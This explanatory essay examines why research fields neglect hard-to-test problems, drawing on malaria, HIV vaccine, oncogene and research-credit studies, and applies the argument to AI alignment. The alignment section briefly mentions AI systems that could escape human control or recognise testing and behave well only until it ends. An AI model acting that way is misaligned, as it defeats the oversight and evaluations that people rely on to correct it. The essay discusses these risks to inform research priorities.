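# Why research fields put too little effort into problems that are slow to pay off or hard to test, and what this means for AI alignment

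## What it means for a field to put too little effort into a problem

Researchers, money and laboratory time are scarce, and scientists do not divide them among problems in proportion to their importance. Some problems that many experts call important occupy only a handful of people for decades, while others attract many researchers. Sociologists and economists of science have offered several explanations, one of which is that, for some problems, researchers have no good way to tell whether an attempted solution works. This matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend, because nobody can yet stage and observe some of the failures that alignment researchers fear most.

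The two main malaria parasites are *Plasmodium falciparum*, which is deadlier, and *Plasmodium vivax*, which is more widespread. Researchers depended on animals and patients' blood for falciparum until the 1970s, when William Trager and J. B. Jensen found a way to keep its blood stages growing continuously in the laboratory. According to *History of the discovery of the malaria parasites and their vectors*, researchers then had as many parasites as they wanted and could test drugs on them directly. *Chemoprotective antimalarials identified through quantitative high-throughput screening of Plasmodium blood and liver* reports testing over 450,000 compounds against cultured falciparum and confirming that 994 worked.

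Nobody has managed the same for vivax, which infects only immature red blood cells, a scarce and short-lived type. Researchers therefore need infected patients or monkeys to study it. Carlton, Sina and Adams (2011), in *Why Is Plasmodium vivax a Neglected Tropical Disease?*, say this makes the research slower and more expensive, so it loses grants to projects with more modern methods. They found that only 12% of the malaria papers published between 1960 and 2010 in PubMed, the main index of medical literature, focused on vivax. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave it 3.0% of their malaria research budget in 2005 and 5.1% in 2009. Two vivax vaccines had reached a first human trial, compared with 23 candidate vaccine antigens for falciparum. The lack of a culture is probably not the whole explanation, since falciparum also kills more people, which Carlton and colleagues think is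 why elimination programmes concentrate on it. Abagero, Dumetz and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-aware transcriptomics reveals selective haplotype persistence in short-term ex vivo cultured Plasmodium*, still call vivax comparatively understudied and give the lack of a long-term culture as part of the reason.

The falciparum culture is a test system, a way to see fairly quickly and reliably whether an attempt at a problem has worked. Nelson (2002), in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, gives examples from engineering, such as the pilot plants in which chemical engineers try out a new process and the wind tunnels in which aircraft designers once tried out wings. A test system does not require a theory. Physicians could see that lime juice prevented scurvy long before anyone had heard of vitamins. But in Nelson's account, performance under controlled conditions must predict performance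 in ordinary use.

That requirement is a matter of degree, and vivax researchers can partly meet it by keeping parasites from a patient alive for about one cycle of growth. Abagero and colleagues found that gene activity stayed much the same over such a cycle, after accounting for the parasites' stage of development. But the median number of genetically distinct strains in 28 infections fell from 4 to 2.5, so the cultured parasites no longer quite matched the infection in the patient. Short-term culture can therefore answer some questions about vivax but will mislead on others. A problem is test-poor if no good test system for it exists yet.

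### Late, uncertain and uncheckable

The feedback delay is the time between doing a piece of research and learning whether it was right or useful. It is a matter of days for a compound tested against the malaria parasite *Plasmodium falciparum*, but may be many years for a new way of teaching children. A payoff can also be uncertain or impossible to check, and these are separate problems from delay, although people who call a problem "long-term" or "high-risk" often treat a long delay as the whole difficulty.

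Research on vivax malaria can have a payoff that is late but easy to check. The parasite lies dormant in the liver and can cause a new attack up to five years after the mosquito bite. If researchers test a drug against these dormant parasites in travellers who have returned to malaria-free countries, any later attack must come from the original infection. The trial will therefore give a clear answer, though it may take years.

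The drug screen against falciparum is the opposite case. Only about one compound in 450 passed, but the results came quickly and the researchers could trust them, so the low success rate did little harm.

In business management, one of Nelson's examples, new practices are hard to test even though results come quickly. A firm that adopts a new practice sees its profits every quarter, but researchers cannot specify what the practice consists of, or separate its effect on profits from everything else that happened to the firm. Education has the same difficulty, and its results also take a long time to appear. Nelson reports that teaching methods that succeeded in a laboratory school have consistently been hard to reproduce elsewhere, and that evaluations are often inconclusive.

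A patient funder can wait for a late payoff, and a funder with many projects can accept a low chance of success on each one. But neither advantage helps much if nobody can tell which projects succeeded.

### Few researchers and slow progress

Two claims about problems that are hard to test are often made together. The first is that such problems attract few people, and the second is that the people who do work on them make slow progress. Carlton and colleagues offer evidence mainly for the first. Nelson argues for the second and is careful to separate it from the first. He grants that know-how has advanced faster in some fields partly because more money went into them, and that drug companies neglected certain tropical diseases because they saw little profit there. But he points out that large differences in progress remain even where demand is strong. Physicians can cure Hodgkin's lymphoma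 and testicular cancer, but they had not been able to cure breast and prostate cancer, although any firm that found a cure would have earned a fortune. Schools of education had also made experiments a priority for many years.

Nelson conjectures that a field develops a strong applied science when its practitioners can run well-defined experiments and get "sharp and reliable feedback" from them. He supports this with cases he chose himself and an earlier finding that industries advance faster when the sciences behind them are strong. That correlation could have another explanation, since a strong science also supplies good tests. Nelson accepts that influence runs both ways, but bets that the ability to experiment matters more than people think.

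Progress on a problem can be slow even when it has plenty of money and people. HIV vaccine research received $859 million in 2010 alone, according to IAVI's *HIV Vaccine Funding Landscape in 2010*, but has yet to produce a vaccine. The next efficacy trial is likely five or more years away (Gray, 2026). Slow progress is therefore not evidence that researchers avoid a problem, and it is even weaker evidence that more of them should work on it.

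### A standard for "too little"

Most evidence about what researchers work on comes from bibliometrics, the study of research by counting and linking publications, authors and citations. The 12% figure for vivax is a bibliometric result, and whether it is low depends on the comparison. The 2023 review *Culture and transfection* gives the parasite's estimated share of the world's malaria cases as 8% in 2000 and 2% in 2020. By that measure vivax had more than its share of papers, although the NIH gave it less than its share of money. By the number of people at risk, however, it had less than its share of papers, because more people live at risk of vivax than of falciparum. The comparison also varies by place, since vivax causes over half of local cases in Nepal and Thailand. The count itself relies on PubMed, which leaves out many national journals, and Carlton and colleagues suspect that it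 therefore misses work by scientists in the countries where vivax is common.

Even with a better denominator, none of these ratios would directly measure what one more vivax researcher would achieve. Economists would ask about that gain, as the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce did in 1879 in a short note on how to divide time and effort among several lines of research. Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013) explains that Peirce weighed how exact a result would be against the resources needed to get it. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, reads the note as an economic model of how scientists should select projects, built on a ratio of marginal utilities, meaning the benefit from a little more effort. If one more researcher would add more value on problem A than on problem B, somebody should move from B to A, and the moves should continue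 until the gain is the same on both. A field under-allocates effort to a problem when moving one more researcher to it would raise the expected total value of research.

A toy model makes the standard exact. Suppose that *n* researchers working on a problem produce an expected value of

*w*(1 − e^(−*kn*))

where *w* is the importance of the problem, or the value of solving it, and *k* is the progress that each researcher makes. One way to arrive at the formula is to give each researcher an independent chance of e^(−*k*) of failing. All *n* of them then fail with probability e^(−*kn*), and 1 − e^(−*kn*) is the chance that at least one succeeds. For small values, *k* is close to a single researcher's chance of success.

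The same curve appears in search theory, which began with military questions such as where to look for a lost or hidden object. Iida (1984) uses it for a searcher who divides effort among boxes and collects a different reward from each, which is nearly the situation here. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) considers the curve fairly realistic for many military searches but clearly flawed for some others.

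Now take 100 researchers and two problems. The testable one has *w* = 1 and *k* = 0.05. The test-poor one is four times as important (*w* = 4), but each researcher makes a fifth of the progress (*k* = 0.01). One more researcher adds roughly *wk*e^(−*kn*), the slope of the curve. With *n* people on the testable problem and 100 − *n* on the other, the two slopes are equal when

0.05e^(−0.05*n*) = 0.04e^(−0.01(100 − *n*))

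Taking logarithms gives 0.06*n* = 1 + ln 1.25, so *n* is about 20. The best split puts roughly 20 researchers on the testable problem and 80 on the one that is hard to test.

| Researchers on testable / test-poor problem | Value from testable problem | Value from test-poor problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 80 / 20 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 1.71 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.92 | 1.57 | 2.49 |
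| 20 / 80 | 0.63 | 2.20 | 2.83 |
| 0 / 100 | 0 | 2.53 | 2.53 |

If 80% of the field works on the testable problem and 20% on the hard-to-test one, the testable problem is nearly exhausted, and one more person would add about 36 times as much value on the hard-to-test problem. The field is then putting far too little effort into the hard-to-test problem. That problem's greater importance is only part of the reason. Even if the two mattered equally, the best split would be about 43% on the testable problem and 57% on the hard-to-test one, because the testable problem runs out of useful work sooner.

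The best split also depends on the size of the field. The first researcher does more good on the testable problem (0.05 against 0.04), and in a field of four, all four should work on it. In a field of ten, the best split is five and five. So a young field can be right to leave a hard-to-test problem alone, but continuing to do so becomes a mistake once the field has grown.

In the malaria case, the claim that progress is slow means that *k* in the formula is small, and the claim that people are in short supply means that *n* is small. Whether *n* is *too* small depends on *k*, *w* and everyone else's choices.

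The model treats *k* as fixed, but a researcher who builds a test system raises it for everyone who comes later. With 80 people on the test-poor problem, raising *k* from 0.01 to 0.05 would increase the value from 2.20 to 3.93. Peirce makes the general point in *§23. Economy of Research* that knowledge which leads to other knowledge is worth more in proportion to the trouble it saves. The model also makes the first researcher the most productive, although a lone researcher without colleagues to criticise the work may achieve very little. It assumes that anybody can work on anything, that progress on one problem never helps with the other, and that a solution is worth the same next year as in thirty years.

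The model's most awkward omission is that nobody knows *w* and *k*. For a testable problem, researchers can at least estimate *k* from their record of successes. A problem that is hard to test has no such record, or none that everyone accepts. This makes *k*, which is needed to judge the allocation, hardest to estimate for the problems that people most suspect are neglected. People can use the model to clarify what they disagree about, but not to settle who is right.

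### Why parts of AI alignment are test-poor

Developers shape the aims of a modern AI system through training rather than writing them in line by line. They train a large model on vast amounts of text, then reward behaviour that human raters or automatic checks score well. The system may learn what the developers meant, or it may learn something else that earned the same scores, such as telling people what they like to hear. AI alignment is research on making AI systems, including ones more capable than today's, pursue the intended aims. It belongs to the wider field of AI safety, which also covers deliberate misuse, robustness (whether a system keeps working under unusual or hostile conditions) and dangerous capabilities, though studies draw the boundary in different places. Much alignment work has good test systems. A researcher testing whether a chatbot flatters users who are wrong, or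 whether a programming assistant cheats on its assignments, can run thousands of trials in a day and count the results.

Other parts of the field have nothing comparable. Some of the feared failures concern systems that do not exist yet, such as one so capable that its human overseers can no longer judge its work. Researchers can experiment on present models instead, but Nelson's requirement is then hard to meet, because they do not know whether results from a weaker system will hold for a much stronger one. Other failures would be dangerous to produce for real. If an experimenter tested a safeguard on a system that was able and inclined to escape human control, and the safeguard failed, the experiment would cause the accident it was meant to prevent. A capable system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over, a difficulty that malaria researchers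 do not face. For problems like these, feedback may not come until people already rely on the system, when a wrong answer could be hard to correct.

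## The view that researchers stay away because the means of testing are missing

The simplest explanation for why too few researchers work on a problem that is hard to test is that they do not expect to make progress. They may work for years without learning whether any of their ideas were right, and will have little to publish or build on in the meantime. On a testable problem, even failures are informative. Researchers can therefore drift towards testable problems without being lazy or cynical.

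The toy model gives an idea of how far the drift could go. Suppose its 100 researchers ignore how important the two problems are, and each wants only the best chance of being the one who solves something. With 80 people on the testable problem and 20 on the test-poor one, each person's chance is about 1.2% on the testable problem and 0.9% on the other, so people still gain by switching to the testable problem. They stop switching only when 99 of the 100 work on it. The total value is then 1.03, compared with 2.83 for the best split.

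The model exaggerates, because real researchers do care about importance. To tell whether they behave even roughly as it describes, we need evidence about which problems researchers choose, but much of the best evidence on testing is about how fast fields advance.

### What makes a problem doable

In the 1980s the sociologist Joan Fujimura observed cancer laboratories and interviewed people who worked there. She argued in 1987 that scientists look for doable problems, in which three levels of work fit together. Somebody must be able to carry out the experiment at the bench. The laboratory must have the staff, skills, space and materials for it. And funders, journals, employers or other scientists must want the result. A laboratory may lack the skills for an ingenious experiment, or be equipped for work that no funder wants.

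Without a working test system, a young scientist has no preliminary data, and a grant application without such data is likely to fail, so the laboratory never acquires the staff and equipment it needs. *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (Fujimura, 1988) gives a small example of research growing once the tools improved. Molecular biologists once separated pieces of DNA by weight in a centrifuge, a method so clumsy that it took "golden hands", and few people attempted experiments that depended on it. Once companies sold standard equipment for electrophoresis, which separates the pieces by drawing them through a gel with an electric current, such experiments flourished.

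Her main case, cancer research, is much larger. Before the mid-1970s scientists studied cancer in cells, animals and patients, but lacked the technology to test ideas about its causes at the level of the gene. In 1973 molecular biologists joined DNA from two very different species, and by 1977 they could copy genes in bacteria and read their sequence fairly quickly. At first only specialists could use these methods, but by the early 1980s a newcomer could buy a manual of recipes, order enzymes by post and obtain DNA samples from a public collection for little more than the cost of shipping. Walter Gilbert, who shared a Nobel Prize for a sequencing method, described a student with no sequencing experience who worked out about 1,000 DNA letters in seven months.

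The methods came with a theory that normal cells contain genes that can turn into cancer genes, or oncogenes, and that many apparently different causes of cancer act through these genes. The theory gave other laboratories something specific to look for. Its proponents also published lists of open questions that the standard methods could address, and sent out samples of the genes. One laboratory received so many requests for samples that a technician worked full-time on filling them.

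Researchers moved into oncogene research in large numbers. The NIH counted 54 oncogene projects with $5.5 million in funding in 1983, and 648 with $103.2 million in 1987. Some of this growth displaced other work. The director of the NIH's National Cancer Institute said in 1983 that chemotherapy research had shrunk by about 30% in six years. One scientist told Fujimura that oncogene research was surging because "the work is doable".

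Cancer was no less important in 1970 than in 1985, so importance cannot explain the rush. But other things had changed besides the methods. Tumour virologists, who had spent years looking for viruses that cause human cancer, were losing funding after a critical review of their programme and needed a new subject. Pharmaceutical companies were also investing. By 1984, in Fujimura's account, people were joining mainly because others had joined, and a graduate student remembered a professor's advice as "There's the funding, go for it." The NIH figures may also overstate the growth, because the NIH created the oncogene category only in 1983, and applicants then had a reason to describe existing work as oncogene research. And since Fujimura chose a case that had already become a bandwagon, she cannot say how often a good standard method fails to attract researchers.

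The scientists who took up oncogene research could quickly find out what a gene did in a cell, but not whether this would help a patient. One of them said of sequencing a gene, "It may not solve the cancer problem, but it will give some information." So the oncogene case is good evidence that doable work attracts people, but weaker evidence that they came because they could test what they ultimately cared about.

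### From testing to understanding

Nelson argues that scientists first learn how to test things in a subject and then come to understand it. His argument is interesting mainly because people who accept that testing matters often assume that understanding comes first.

He starts from the link between fast-moving industries and strong sciences. In a survey of industrial research managers, most said the academic fields that helped them most were applied ones such as materials science and computer science. Fewer named physics or mathematics. An applied science helps an inventor see which paths are promising and provides quick, cheap ways to test them "offline", meaning away from the factory, hospital or school where people will use the result.

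But this leaves open why some applied sciences are strong. Nelson conjectures that the answer is a cycle of experiment and feedback. Engineers vary a design, some variants fail in surprising ways, and the failures give scientists something definite to explain. The explanations suggest better designs and better tests. The cycle can start only if people can isolate the practice from its surroundings, describe it precisely enough for others to repeat it, and shield it in use from whatever the experiment left out. A field that cannot do these things lacks a way to check its theories and will also have trouble developing theories worth checking.

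Sociologists have extended the argument to natural science as a whole. Scholars made careful observations long before the seventeenth century, so observation alone cannot explain why discovery sped up then. These sociologists attribute the change to a lineage of research equipment. Scientists kept modifying their instruments, each modification produced new phenomena, and moving on to the next discovery became more prestigious than continuing to dispute the last one. On this account, the social sciences settle fewer arguments because they have plenty of data but no such lineage. If this is right, a missing test system also affects recruitment, because ambitious people can make a name faster in fields where the equipment keeps producing new phenomena.

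There are exceptions. Radio grew out of physics research that nobody did with radio in mind. Astronomers cannot experiment on stars, though Nelson points out that they can borrow results from laboratory physics and make very precise observations. General relativity fits this view less well, because theorists developed it for years with little new data.

Nelson gets most of his evidence from comparing medicine with education. Both try to help individuals and depend on their cooperation. Medicine has the advantage that many of its treatments are substances. A doctor who tells a patient to take aspirin can be fairly sure it is the same substance that was used in the trial, and researchers can often try a substance on animals first. A teaching method, by contrast, consists largely of what a particular teacher does with a particular class, and the teacher may not be able to describe it.

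When education researchers get precise results, they have usually studied something other than classroom teaching. Nelson notes that brain science has produced detailed and reliable findings about perception and thinking because its experiments are tightly controlled and far removed from a classroom. Research closer to the classroom yields advice such as that teachers should engage with what pupils already believe. That is probably true, but teachers must still work out mostly for themselves how to do it.

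Comparing medicine with education could not establish much by itself, because the two differ in so many ways, including funding. The comparisons within medicine are more convincing. Nelson finds that medical research is little more powerful than education research where doctors cannot reduce a treatment to a substance or a clear procedure, or cannot separate its effect from everything else in a patient's life, as with obesity. The same is true of research on environmental causes of cancer, about which animal tests reveal little. Breast cancer treatments are physical and well specified, but Nelson notes that doctors had disputed for decades which of them worked, because they could not get clear evidence. So the trouble with education is not just that it involves people and unspoken skills.

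A better test of this view than hand-picked examples would be to sort many similar problems by how easily researchers can experiment on them, and see which were solved.

### Vaccines for 34 diseases

Yaqub (2015), in *Explaining Variation in Medical Innovation*, comes close to doing this for vaccines. He was dissatisfied with explanations based on money, because some poorly funded vaccine programmes have succeeded and some well-funded ones have failed. Calling the failures "technically difficult" doesn't explain them either. Yaqub proposes that difficulty depends largely on whether it is safe to learn by trying vaccines on people, and whether an animal develops a similar enough disease to learn from instead. Either safe human testing or a suitable animal may be enough, but a developer who has neither is stuck.

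He sorted 34 diseases accordingly. He first made sure every combination was represented, then drew diseases at random from a British government list of dangerous microbes. A microbe counts as safe if the symptoms it causes normally clear up, perhaps with routine treatment.

| | Good animal model | No good animal model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe enough to learn in humans | 5 diseases: influenza, tetanus, cholera, typhoid, streptococcal sepsis | 6 diseases: measles, mumps, rubella, adenovirus, chickenpox, whooping cough |
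| Not safe enough to learn in humans | 13 diseases: polio, hepatitis A, hepatitis B, meningitis, diphtheria, yellow fever, anthrax, rabies, papillomavirus disease, rotavirus disease, chlamydia, syphilis, Ebola | 10 diseases: AIDS, tuberculosis, malaria, dengue, gonorrhoea, hepatitis C, and diseases caused by Epstein-Barr virus, herpes simplex, *Shigella* and cytomegalovirus |

When Yaqub revised the paper in 2017, vaccines existed for 20 of the 24 diseases that had at least one of the two ways of learning. For the ten diseases that had neither, he could point only to poor vaccines, such as those against tuberculosis and malaria. The six childhood and respiratory infections in the top right-hand corner suggest that progress doesn't depend entirely on animal models. Developers had no good animal model for measles or mumps, but they could proceed by trial and error in people because these diseases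 are not usually life-threatening.

Polio, diphtheria and yellow fever all began in the bottom right-hand corner, with no safe way to learn about them in people and no good animal model. Researchers then developed better techniques and animal models, which moved all three diseases out of that corner, and a vaccine followed in each case. Monkeys do not normally catch polio, but the virus paralyses them if an experimenter injects it directly into the brain. People do not get polio this way, but the paralysis gave Isabel Morgan and others a clearly visible result to work with.

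These moves are stronger evidence than the table, because the disease stayed the same while the means of testing changed. They still do not rule out a common cause. Virology was improving generally, and better methods for handling viruses would have helped researchers make both animal models and vaccines.

The four diseases that had a means of testing but no vaccine in 2017 were chlamydia, syphilis, streptococcal sepsis and Ebola. Yaqub thinks antibiotics reduced demand for a vaccine against the first three. Typhoid had a vaccine, but developers did little to improve it for nearly a century, presumably because rich countries had cleaned up their water. A good test system evidently does not attract much effort when nobody will pay for the result.

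Ebola is no longer on the list. Years before the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016, researchers had protected monkeys with several candidate vaccines. The epidemic made a vaccine urgent, and European and American regulators approved one in 2019. This is what we would expect if the tests existed and only the demand was missing.

Malaria and dengue fit the theory less well, because researchers had neither a safe way to learn from tests in people nor a good animal model for either disease, yet both now have licensed vaccines. The World Health Organization recommended a first malaria vaccine in 2021, after more than thirty years of development, and a second in 2023. The first dengue vaccine, licensed in 2015, was later found to raise the risk of severe illness in people who had never had dengue, and another followed in 2022. Yaqub could reply that the vaccines came late and that the early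 ones were flawed, but a theory that allows for no vaccine, a late vaccine or a weak vaccine is hard to disprove.

Yaqub may also have misclassified malaria. Doctors can cure falciparum malaria with drugs, so the developers of the first vaccine could let infected mosquitoes bite vaccinated volunteers and see who became infected. By Yaqub's own definition, that arguably makes malaria safe to learn in humans, in which case the vaccine supports his view after all. He may have made the opposite mistake with tetanus, which he classes as safe although it often kills people who do not get intensive care. Yaqub avoided the official risk ratings because they partly depend on whether a vaccine exists. But judgments about whether an animal model is good enough could also depend on that, because a model looks much better once somebody has used it to make a vaccine.

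### Why money has not produced an HIV vaccine

Yaqub chose HIV for close study because the usual explanations do not apply to it. The potential market was large, the disease had a high public profile, and money was plentiful.

Researchers cannot safely use people to test experimental HIV vaccines, because the body does not clear the virus and a volunteer accidentally infected by a vaccine would be infected permanently. For the same reason, developers have no example of recovery to copy, whereas most vaccines began with the observation that people who recover from a disease do not catch it again. The virus also changes so fast that after six years a single patient can carry as much variety as a worldwide influenza outbreak.

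Animal models are not much better. HIV infects chimpanzees but does not give them AIDS, so tests on them can show whether a vaccine prevents infection but not whether it slows the disease. Researchers therefore turned to a related monkey virus, and later engineered hybrids of the two viruses that can cause a fatal AIDS-like illness within a year instead of ten. This was progress, but research groups used different virus strains and macaque species, so their results were hard to compare. Nor did anyone know whether success in monkeys would carry over to people. Yaqub quotes a review warning that a vaccine that worked perfectly in every animal model might still fail in humans, and that a good human vaccine might show no benefit in animals.

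The lack of tests also determined what kind of HIV vaccine developers tried to make. Most earlier vaccines against viruses contained the whole virus, either killed or weakened. A weakened HIV might regain its strength, or cause AIDS after thirty years instead of ten, and a trial to rule that out would have to last thirty years. Developers therefore made vaccines from fragments of the virus, which cannot cause the disease but also give the immune system less to recognise. The first to reach a major trial, in 1999, failed completely. Investigators stopped another trial in 2007 when more people were becoming infected in the vaccinated group than in the placebo group. A third trial, which enrolled about 16,000 people and cost $119 million, reported a small, temporary benefit in 2009.

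Weak vaccines cost the most to test because they need the largest trials. Suppose that 2% of the placebo group would catch HIV during a trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a vaccine that prevents four infections in five, at the usual 5% significance level, investigators need about 720 people in each group. If the vaccine prevents only three infections in ten, they need about 7,300. A field that has only weaker candidates can therefore run fewer trials on the same budget. Researchers also learn little from a trial of a finished vaccine, because it can show that the vaccine failed without showing what to change.

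Developers of HIV drugs may have had animal models as poor as those for HIV vaccines, but they could learn from patients. People dying of AIDS were willing to take AZT, an early and very toxic drug, and doctors could see what it did and improve on it. Combinations of drugs now keep the virus at undetectable levels. The comparison involves the same virus but different incentives, since companies generally earn more from drugs that patients take every day than from vaccines.

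The drugs have also made vaccines harder to test. Investigators are ethically required to treat volunteers who become infected during a trial, and the treatment then hides any delay in the disease that the vaccine might have caused. Whether a problem is test-poor therefore depends on the kind of solution researchers have in mind, and can change when someone finds a different one.

### Do better tests bring in more people?

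Funders have spent heavily on HIV vaccines despite slow progress. Yaqub reports that vaccines took 64% of all research spending on HIV and 71% on dengue, compared with 19% on malaria and 20% on tuberculosis, although he puts all four diseases in the most difficult group. For typhoid and cholera, where testing is easiest, the shares were only 10% and 11%. These are shares of each disease's own budget, so they do not measure the total effort. But if funders simply put money where testing was easiest, the pattern should be roughly the opposite. Yaqub suspects that HIV and dengue vaccines were getting too much of the money.

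Funders with a public mission may behave differently from individual scientists, who have to find a project that works. One way to learn how scientists behave would be to make a test system suddenly easier to use and see who starts using it. Something close to this happened in the late 1990s with genetically engineered mice. Scientists alter the genes of these mice so that they develop a disease or lack some function, then use them to test ideas about that disease or function. Patents and licence terms restricted the use of some of these mice until the NIH reached agreements that relaxed the restrictions for academics.

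In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) linked individual mice to the papers that first described them, then followed the later research that built on each paper. They measured how much this follow-on research changed for the mice that came under the agreements, and subtracted the change over the same period for the mice that did not. The subtraction was needed because research with mice was growing anyway. The result is a fair estimate of the agreements' effect if follow-on research would otherwise have grown at the same rate for both groups.

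Follow-on research increased significantly. Murray and colleagues found that new researchers entered the field, and that most of the increase came from scientists exploring a wider range of research directions. This matters because cheaper access could just as well have led the same laboratories to do more of the same experiments.

This is better evidence about recruitment than the oncogene case because it has a comparison group, but it concerns a smaller change. The mice already existed, and specialists already knew how to use them. Getting permission to use them became cheaper and easier. The result supports Fujimura's point that researchers take up a problem when the method is easy to bring into their own laboratories, but it does not show how many would take up a problem that had never had a test system. It also does not show that the newcomers did more useful work with the mice than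 they would have done otherwise.

Hepatitis C offers an imperfect way to check whether researchers enter a field once they have the means of testing. Scientists identified the virus in 1989 but could not grow it properly in the laboratory until 2005, when several groups succeeded with a strain from a Japanese patient. One could count the papers and authors before and after 2005, but even a sharp rise would be difficult to interpret. Since 1999 researchers had been able to make part of the virus's genetic material copy itself in cells, which was enough for drug companies to start screening compounds. By 2005 the companies were competing for a very profitable cure, and they had one within a decade, though there is still no vaccine. Newcomers might have come because they could now grow the virus, or because of the money and excitement around the drugs.

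## The view that the reward system favours quick and safe results

A lack of reward can keep researchers away from a problem, just as money and excitement may have drawn them to hepatitis C. Some sociologists and economists therefore blame the neglect of slow or hard-to-test problems on the way science awards credit, jobs and grants. Even a problem with a good test could attract few people if the test takes fifteen years and their next job decision comes in three.

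By custom, credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first. Credit helps scientists get jobs, grants and prizes, so this priority rule gives them a reason to choose problems they can finish before anyone else. Failing to finish can be worse than finishing second. Someone who works for eight years without finishing has nothing to publish, whereas Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that structural biologists whom a rival had beaten were only 2.6% less likely to publish.

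Employers and funders also decide every few years whom to support. A researcher on a three-year contract who starts a ten-year project will have to apply for the next job with the project unfinished. The hiring committee can count papers and judge whether the applicant's experiments were sound, but it will struggle to tell a promising unfinished idea from a hopeless one. If the problem is hard to test, the committee may struggle to judge finished ideas too.

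A field could become cautious even if no scientist thought about incentives. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) points out that success at risky work is often hard to repeat. A cautious research group can train students to continue its successful projects, while a group that succeeded at a risky project may have little to pass on except a willingness to take risks. Over several academic generations, more of the field's successful groups would then descend from cautious ones.

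### How credit divides the 100 researchers

The toy model gives a sense of how much the size of the reward matters. Its 100 researchers choose between a testable problem (*w* = 1, *k* = 0.05) and a test-poor one (*w* = 4, *k* = 0.01), and the best split is 20 to 80. Suppose that solving a problem brings credit *c*, and that the *n* people working on it share the expected credit equally. Each of them then expects

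*c*(1 − e^(−*kn*))/*n*

and people move to whichever problem offers them more, until nobody gains by moving.

If both problems carry the same credit, people go where their chance of success is best, so 99 of them again work on the testable one. Each expects credit of (1 − e^(−4.95))/99 = 0.0100, about the same as the one person left on the test-poor problem. If credit follows importance, so that the test-poor problem carries four times as much, only 25 people work on the testable problem. They expect (1 − e^(−1.25))/25 = 0.0285 each, and the other 75 expect 4(1 − e^(−0.75))/75 = 0.0281 each. Nobody would gain by switching, because one more person on the testable problem would lower each person's expected credit there to 0.0280.

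| Credit for the test-poor problem (testable = 1) | Researchers on testable / test-poor problem | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 / 1 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 58 / 42 | 2.32 |
| 4 | 25 / 75 | 2.82 |
| Best possible split | 20 / 80 | 2.83 |

In this model, competition for credit does hardly any harm as long as the credit matches the importance of the problem. Almost all of the damage in the table comes from credit that is too small for the problem's importance. Competition puts five too many people on the testable problem, because a newcomer's share of the credit comes partly out of colleagues' shares. At the 25 to 75 split, someone who joins either problem can expect about 0.028 in credit, but adds only 0.014 to the total value on the testable problem and 0.019 on the test-poor one.

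Deadlines can leave a field's hardest problem with almost no one working on it, even when the field values that problem correctly. Suppose colleagues would give four times as much credit for solving the hard-to-test problem as for solving the testable one, but the credit arrives before the researcher's next job decision only half the time and is worth nothing afterwards. The hard-to-test problem then effectively earns only twice as much credit, and 58 people choose the testable one. If the credit arrives in time in only a quarter of cases, 99 people choose the testable one.

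### What the race models add

*The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) offers a fuller economic model of how firms choose research directions. In this model, firms choose badly in two ways. They race towards easy but less valuable inventions, and they also work on difficult inventions when they can keep a larger part of the social value. Self-interest can therefore push people towards hard problems if they will own the results.

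Bryan and Lemus doubt that patents and prizes can correct this, because setting the right rewards requires knowledge about inventions that firms could have made but did not. In an earlier abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017) reproduced, they warn that such policies may leave society worse off than no policy. Setting the right credit for a test-poor problem is difficult for the same reason, since nobody knows its *w* and *k*.

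In the model in *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021), too many resources go into the areas with the highest returns, and firms tackle good problems too soon. According to a 2017 abstract by Hopenhayn and Squintani, this happens because the market ignores the future value of an unsolved problem. If one laboratory solves a problem a year before another would have, society gains one year's use of the solution, but the first laboratory may take all the credit. Firms keep crowding in until the total value of research is no higher than if everyone had worked on the least valuable problem that anybody solves.

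Hopenhayn and Squintani's model fits poorly with the simple version of the reward view. The crowded areas in the model have high social payoffs as well as high private ones, so the model does not predict that firms will avoid important problems. It predicts that they will neglect a hard-to-test problem only if slow progress makes the return on working on it look low.

### Risky papers and late recognition

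Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, tried to measure whether risk is rewarded. Using about 6.5 million abstracts from biomedicine and chemistry, they linked two chemicals whenever an index listed both for the same article. Of the links in articles from 1983 to 2008, 85.8% repeated a link already in the literature, 12.4% joined two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% involved a new chemical. These shares barely changed, although the number of possible new links grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known links.

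Once published, the risky articles were cited more. Over the next three years, articles that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average, compared with 11.00 for articles with a new link and 12.90 for articles with a new chemical. A scientist who wanted only citations should therefore try for a new link if such a project succeeds at least 76% as often as a safe one (8.38/11.00), and for a new chemical if it succeeds at least 65% as often. Foster and colleagues think risky projects succeed less often than that. In *Pressure to 'publish or perish' may discourage innovative research, study suggests* (2015), a press release for the published version of the study, Foster calls innovative research "a gamble whose payoff, on average, does not justify the risk".

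That conclusion depends on a guess, because failed projects leave no article to count. If the guess is right, scientists take more risks than citations alone would justify. Foster and colleagues think scientists do this in the hope of exceptional recognition, since winners of 137 scientific prizes had made risky moves more often than other scientists. However, prize committees see only the risky projects that succeeded, so the winners may just have been luckier.

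A risky project of this kind is not necessarily hard to test. A chemist can check a new link between two chemicals about as easily as an old one. The study is evidence that rewards discourage risk, and it applies to hard-to-test problems only to the extent that they are also risky.

Citations come late to some kinds of work. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) called a paper novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined, with an allowance for how difficult the combination was. They followed the citations of 1,056,936 articles published in 2001, and found that citations varied more among novel papers than among others. In their summary for VoxEU, an economics website, they report that novel papers were less likely to be among the most cited when they counted citations over fewer than five years. Novel papers had a significantly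 higher chance of being a big hit only after at least nine years, whereas standard indicators count citations over two or three.

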